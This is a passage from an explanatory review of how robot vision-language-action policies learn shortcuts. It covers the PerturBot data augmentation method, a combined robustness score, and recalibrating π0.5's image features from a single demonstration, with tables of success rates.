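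In another experiment, all the banana demonstrations had one camera and a yellow tablecloth, and all the watermelon demonstrations had the other camera and no cloth. The researchers used software to paste each fruit into the other scene, and the shortcut score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. A grip recorded for a banana may not fit a watermelon, so this mainly shows that the arm headed for the right object more often. The researchers analysed the shortcut score here rather than task success.

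These were small datasets with shortcuts the researchers had built in. They acknowledged in 2025 that they had not shown that augmentation works on the full Open X-Embodiment collection, where the computation required and flaws in the generated images could be serious obstacles. They also had not identified which shortcuts models learn from that collection.

### Perturbing several inputs at once

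*PERTURBOT* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) tested a remedy for three shortcuts in π0.5. An object close to the wrist camera can draw the arm away from the requested object. A familiar noun can trigger the usual action even when the verb has changed, so the robot grasps the bowl when told to "push the bowl". The arm may also lift after the gripper closes on nothing, because in every successful demonstration a lift follows the closing.

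PerturBot changes the training data in three ways:

- An image generator adds objects to the wrist-camera images, away from the gripper's path. The researchers reject edits that hide the target or would require a different movement.
- A vision-language model writes more precise instructions, such as which hand grasps which mug and where.
- The training data includes short recordings of random movements and failed attempts. Each segment gets an instruction that describes what the arm actually did, such as "move the empty gripper left and open it".

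The last change keeps the action and corrects the instruction, whereas relabelling does the reverse. The recordings contain no examples of the robot recovering from a failure.

The researchers tested each policy on the same 50 real layouts, in which the arm had to put a named object in a named container. In 50 further trials each, they placed a distracting object near the wrist camera or forced the gripper to close on nothing. The margins are half-widths of 95% intervals.

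| Training | Success | Diverted by the nearby object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% ± 14 | 68% ± 13 | 82% ± 11 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% ± 14 | 66% ± 13 | 80% ± 11 |
| 500, with added objects | 52% ± 14 | 36% ± 13 | 80% ± 11 |
| 500, with detailed instructions | 54% ± 14 | 62% ± 14 | 78% ± 11 |
| 500, with relabelled recordings | 56% ± 14 | 64% ± 13 | 44% ± 14 |
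| 500, with all three (PerturBot) | 84% ± 10 | 20% ± 11 | 24% ± 12 |
| 500, wrist camera removed | 26% ± 12 | 12% ± 9 | 88% ± 9 |

The full method's advantage over ordinary training is far larger than the margins of error. The gains in success from single changes are within those margins, but two of the changes clearly reduced the shortcut they targeted. The margins account for random variation in the test attempts but not in training.

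Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations barely affected either shortcut. In a separate comparison with three training runs per setting, PerturBot needed only 125 ordinary demonstrations to match the success achieved with 1,000. It also used 400 recordings of random and failed movements, each only 5 to 10 seconds long.

Success was 40% when the researchers placed the added objects anywhere in the image, including in the gripper's path, and 52% when they kept the path clear. The difference is consistent with blocked paths making the recorded actions wrong, but it is within the margins of error.

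In simulation, the researchers tested the verb shortcut by restoring one task's starting scene and giving the instruction for another task with the same object. Ordinary π0.5 followed the instruction in 36 of 100 attempts and performed the familiar action in 52. PerturBot followed the instruction in 71 and performed the familiar action in 19.

The row without a wrist camera shows the risk of judging a policy only by its resistance to distraction. That policy was the least distracted but also the least successful. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score that combines two tests. $R$ measures how much the predicted action changes after an edit that should not matter, and $S$ measures how much of the required change the policy makes after an edit that should matter. The score is

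$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores its input has $R=0$ and $S=0$, so it scores 0. A policy that colour augmentation has made colour-blind would likewise do well on the first test and badly on the second. Across 36 trained policies, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86) with success on the shortcut tests, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Computing the score requires no robot attempts, but someone has to record the correct action for each edit that matters.

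### Recalibrating the model with one demonstration

Changing the training data may be unnecessary if the model already has the right skill and only misreads the new images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, make this argument about camera changes. They leave the part of π0.5 that chooses actions unchanged and adjust only the image features it receives. Their simplest version is

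$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta,$$

where $F$ is the set of image features, $\gamma$ rescales each feature and $\beta$ shifts it. The same adjustment applies everywhere in every image. The features have 2,048 dimensions, so the method learns only 4,096 numbers. A second version makes small changes inside the image network itself and learns 4.7 million.

Both learn from one demonstration per task, recorded under the new conditions. The table gives success rates on simulated LIBERO tasks. The last row is for a common method that makes small changes throughout the model, trained on the same demonstrations.

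| Adaptation of π0.5 | Numbers learned | New cameras | New lighting | New textures | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Rescaling and shifting | 4,096 | 87.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Changes to the image network | 4.7 million | 90.8% | 96.8% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| Changes throughout the model | 467 million | 90.3% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

π0.5 needed almost no help with lighting, textures or noise in these tests. With new cameras, so small an adjustment could hardly have taught the model new movements, so most of the original failure must have come from misread images. The last two rows are nearly equal, which suggests that the demonstration from the new camera mattered more than the choice of which weights to train. The main advantage of the smaller versions is that they are cheap to store and train.

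Recalibration is harder to compare with augmentation. The OpenVLA-OFT model retrained on LIBERO-Plus data averaged 65.2% on the same new cameras, but it started from a different, weaker base model. It reached 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus's own benchmark. The two methods differ more clearly in the resources they require.

| Remedy | Extra data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on LIBERO-Plus data | More than 20,000 simulated replays | 100,000 steps on eight processors |
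| PerturBot | 400 short recordings, edited images and detailed instructions | About four days on eight processors, the same as ordinary fine-tuning |
| Recalibration | One demonstration per task under the new conditions | 2,000 steps on one processor |

Recalibration takes much less work for one new camera position, but the owner has to know that the camera has moved and record demonstrations. At the recording rates given earlier, recording them for the 40 LIBERO tasks would take between half an hour and about four hours, and the owner may have to repeat it after the next move. Augmentation takes more work at the start but can cover a range of positions before the robot encounters them.

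Li and colleagues also tested recalibration on a real arm, using one demonstration from a new viewpoint for each of five tasks. They describe the results as consistently successful but give no success rates, so the size of the benefit outside simulation is unknown.

Recalibration may also leave shortcuts in place. In the two-laboratory example, it could help a policy recognise the drawer and the mug from a new camera. But the part of the model that chooses the action stays frozen, so if it has learned to pick up the mug whenever the walls are brick, it may keep doing so. One demonstration of opening the drawer in laboratory B might train the image network to remove the difference between the walls, but the experiments did not test this. Swapping the cameras between tasks, as Xing and colleagues did, and then recalibrating the policy would show whether the arm follows the instruction.
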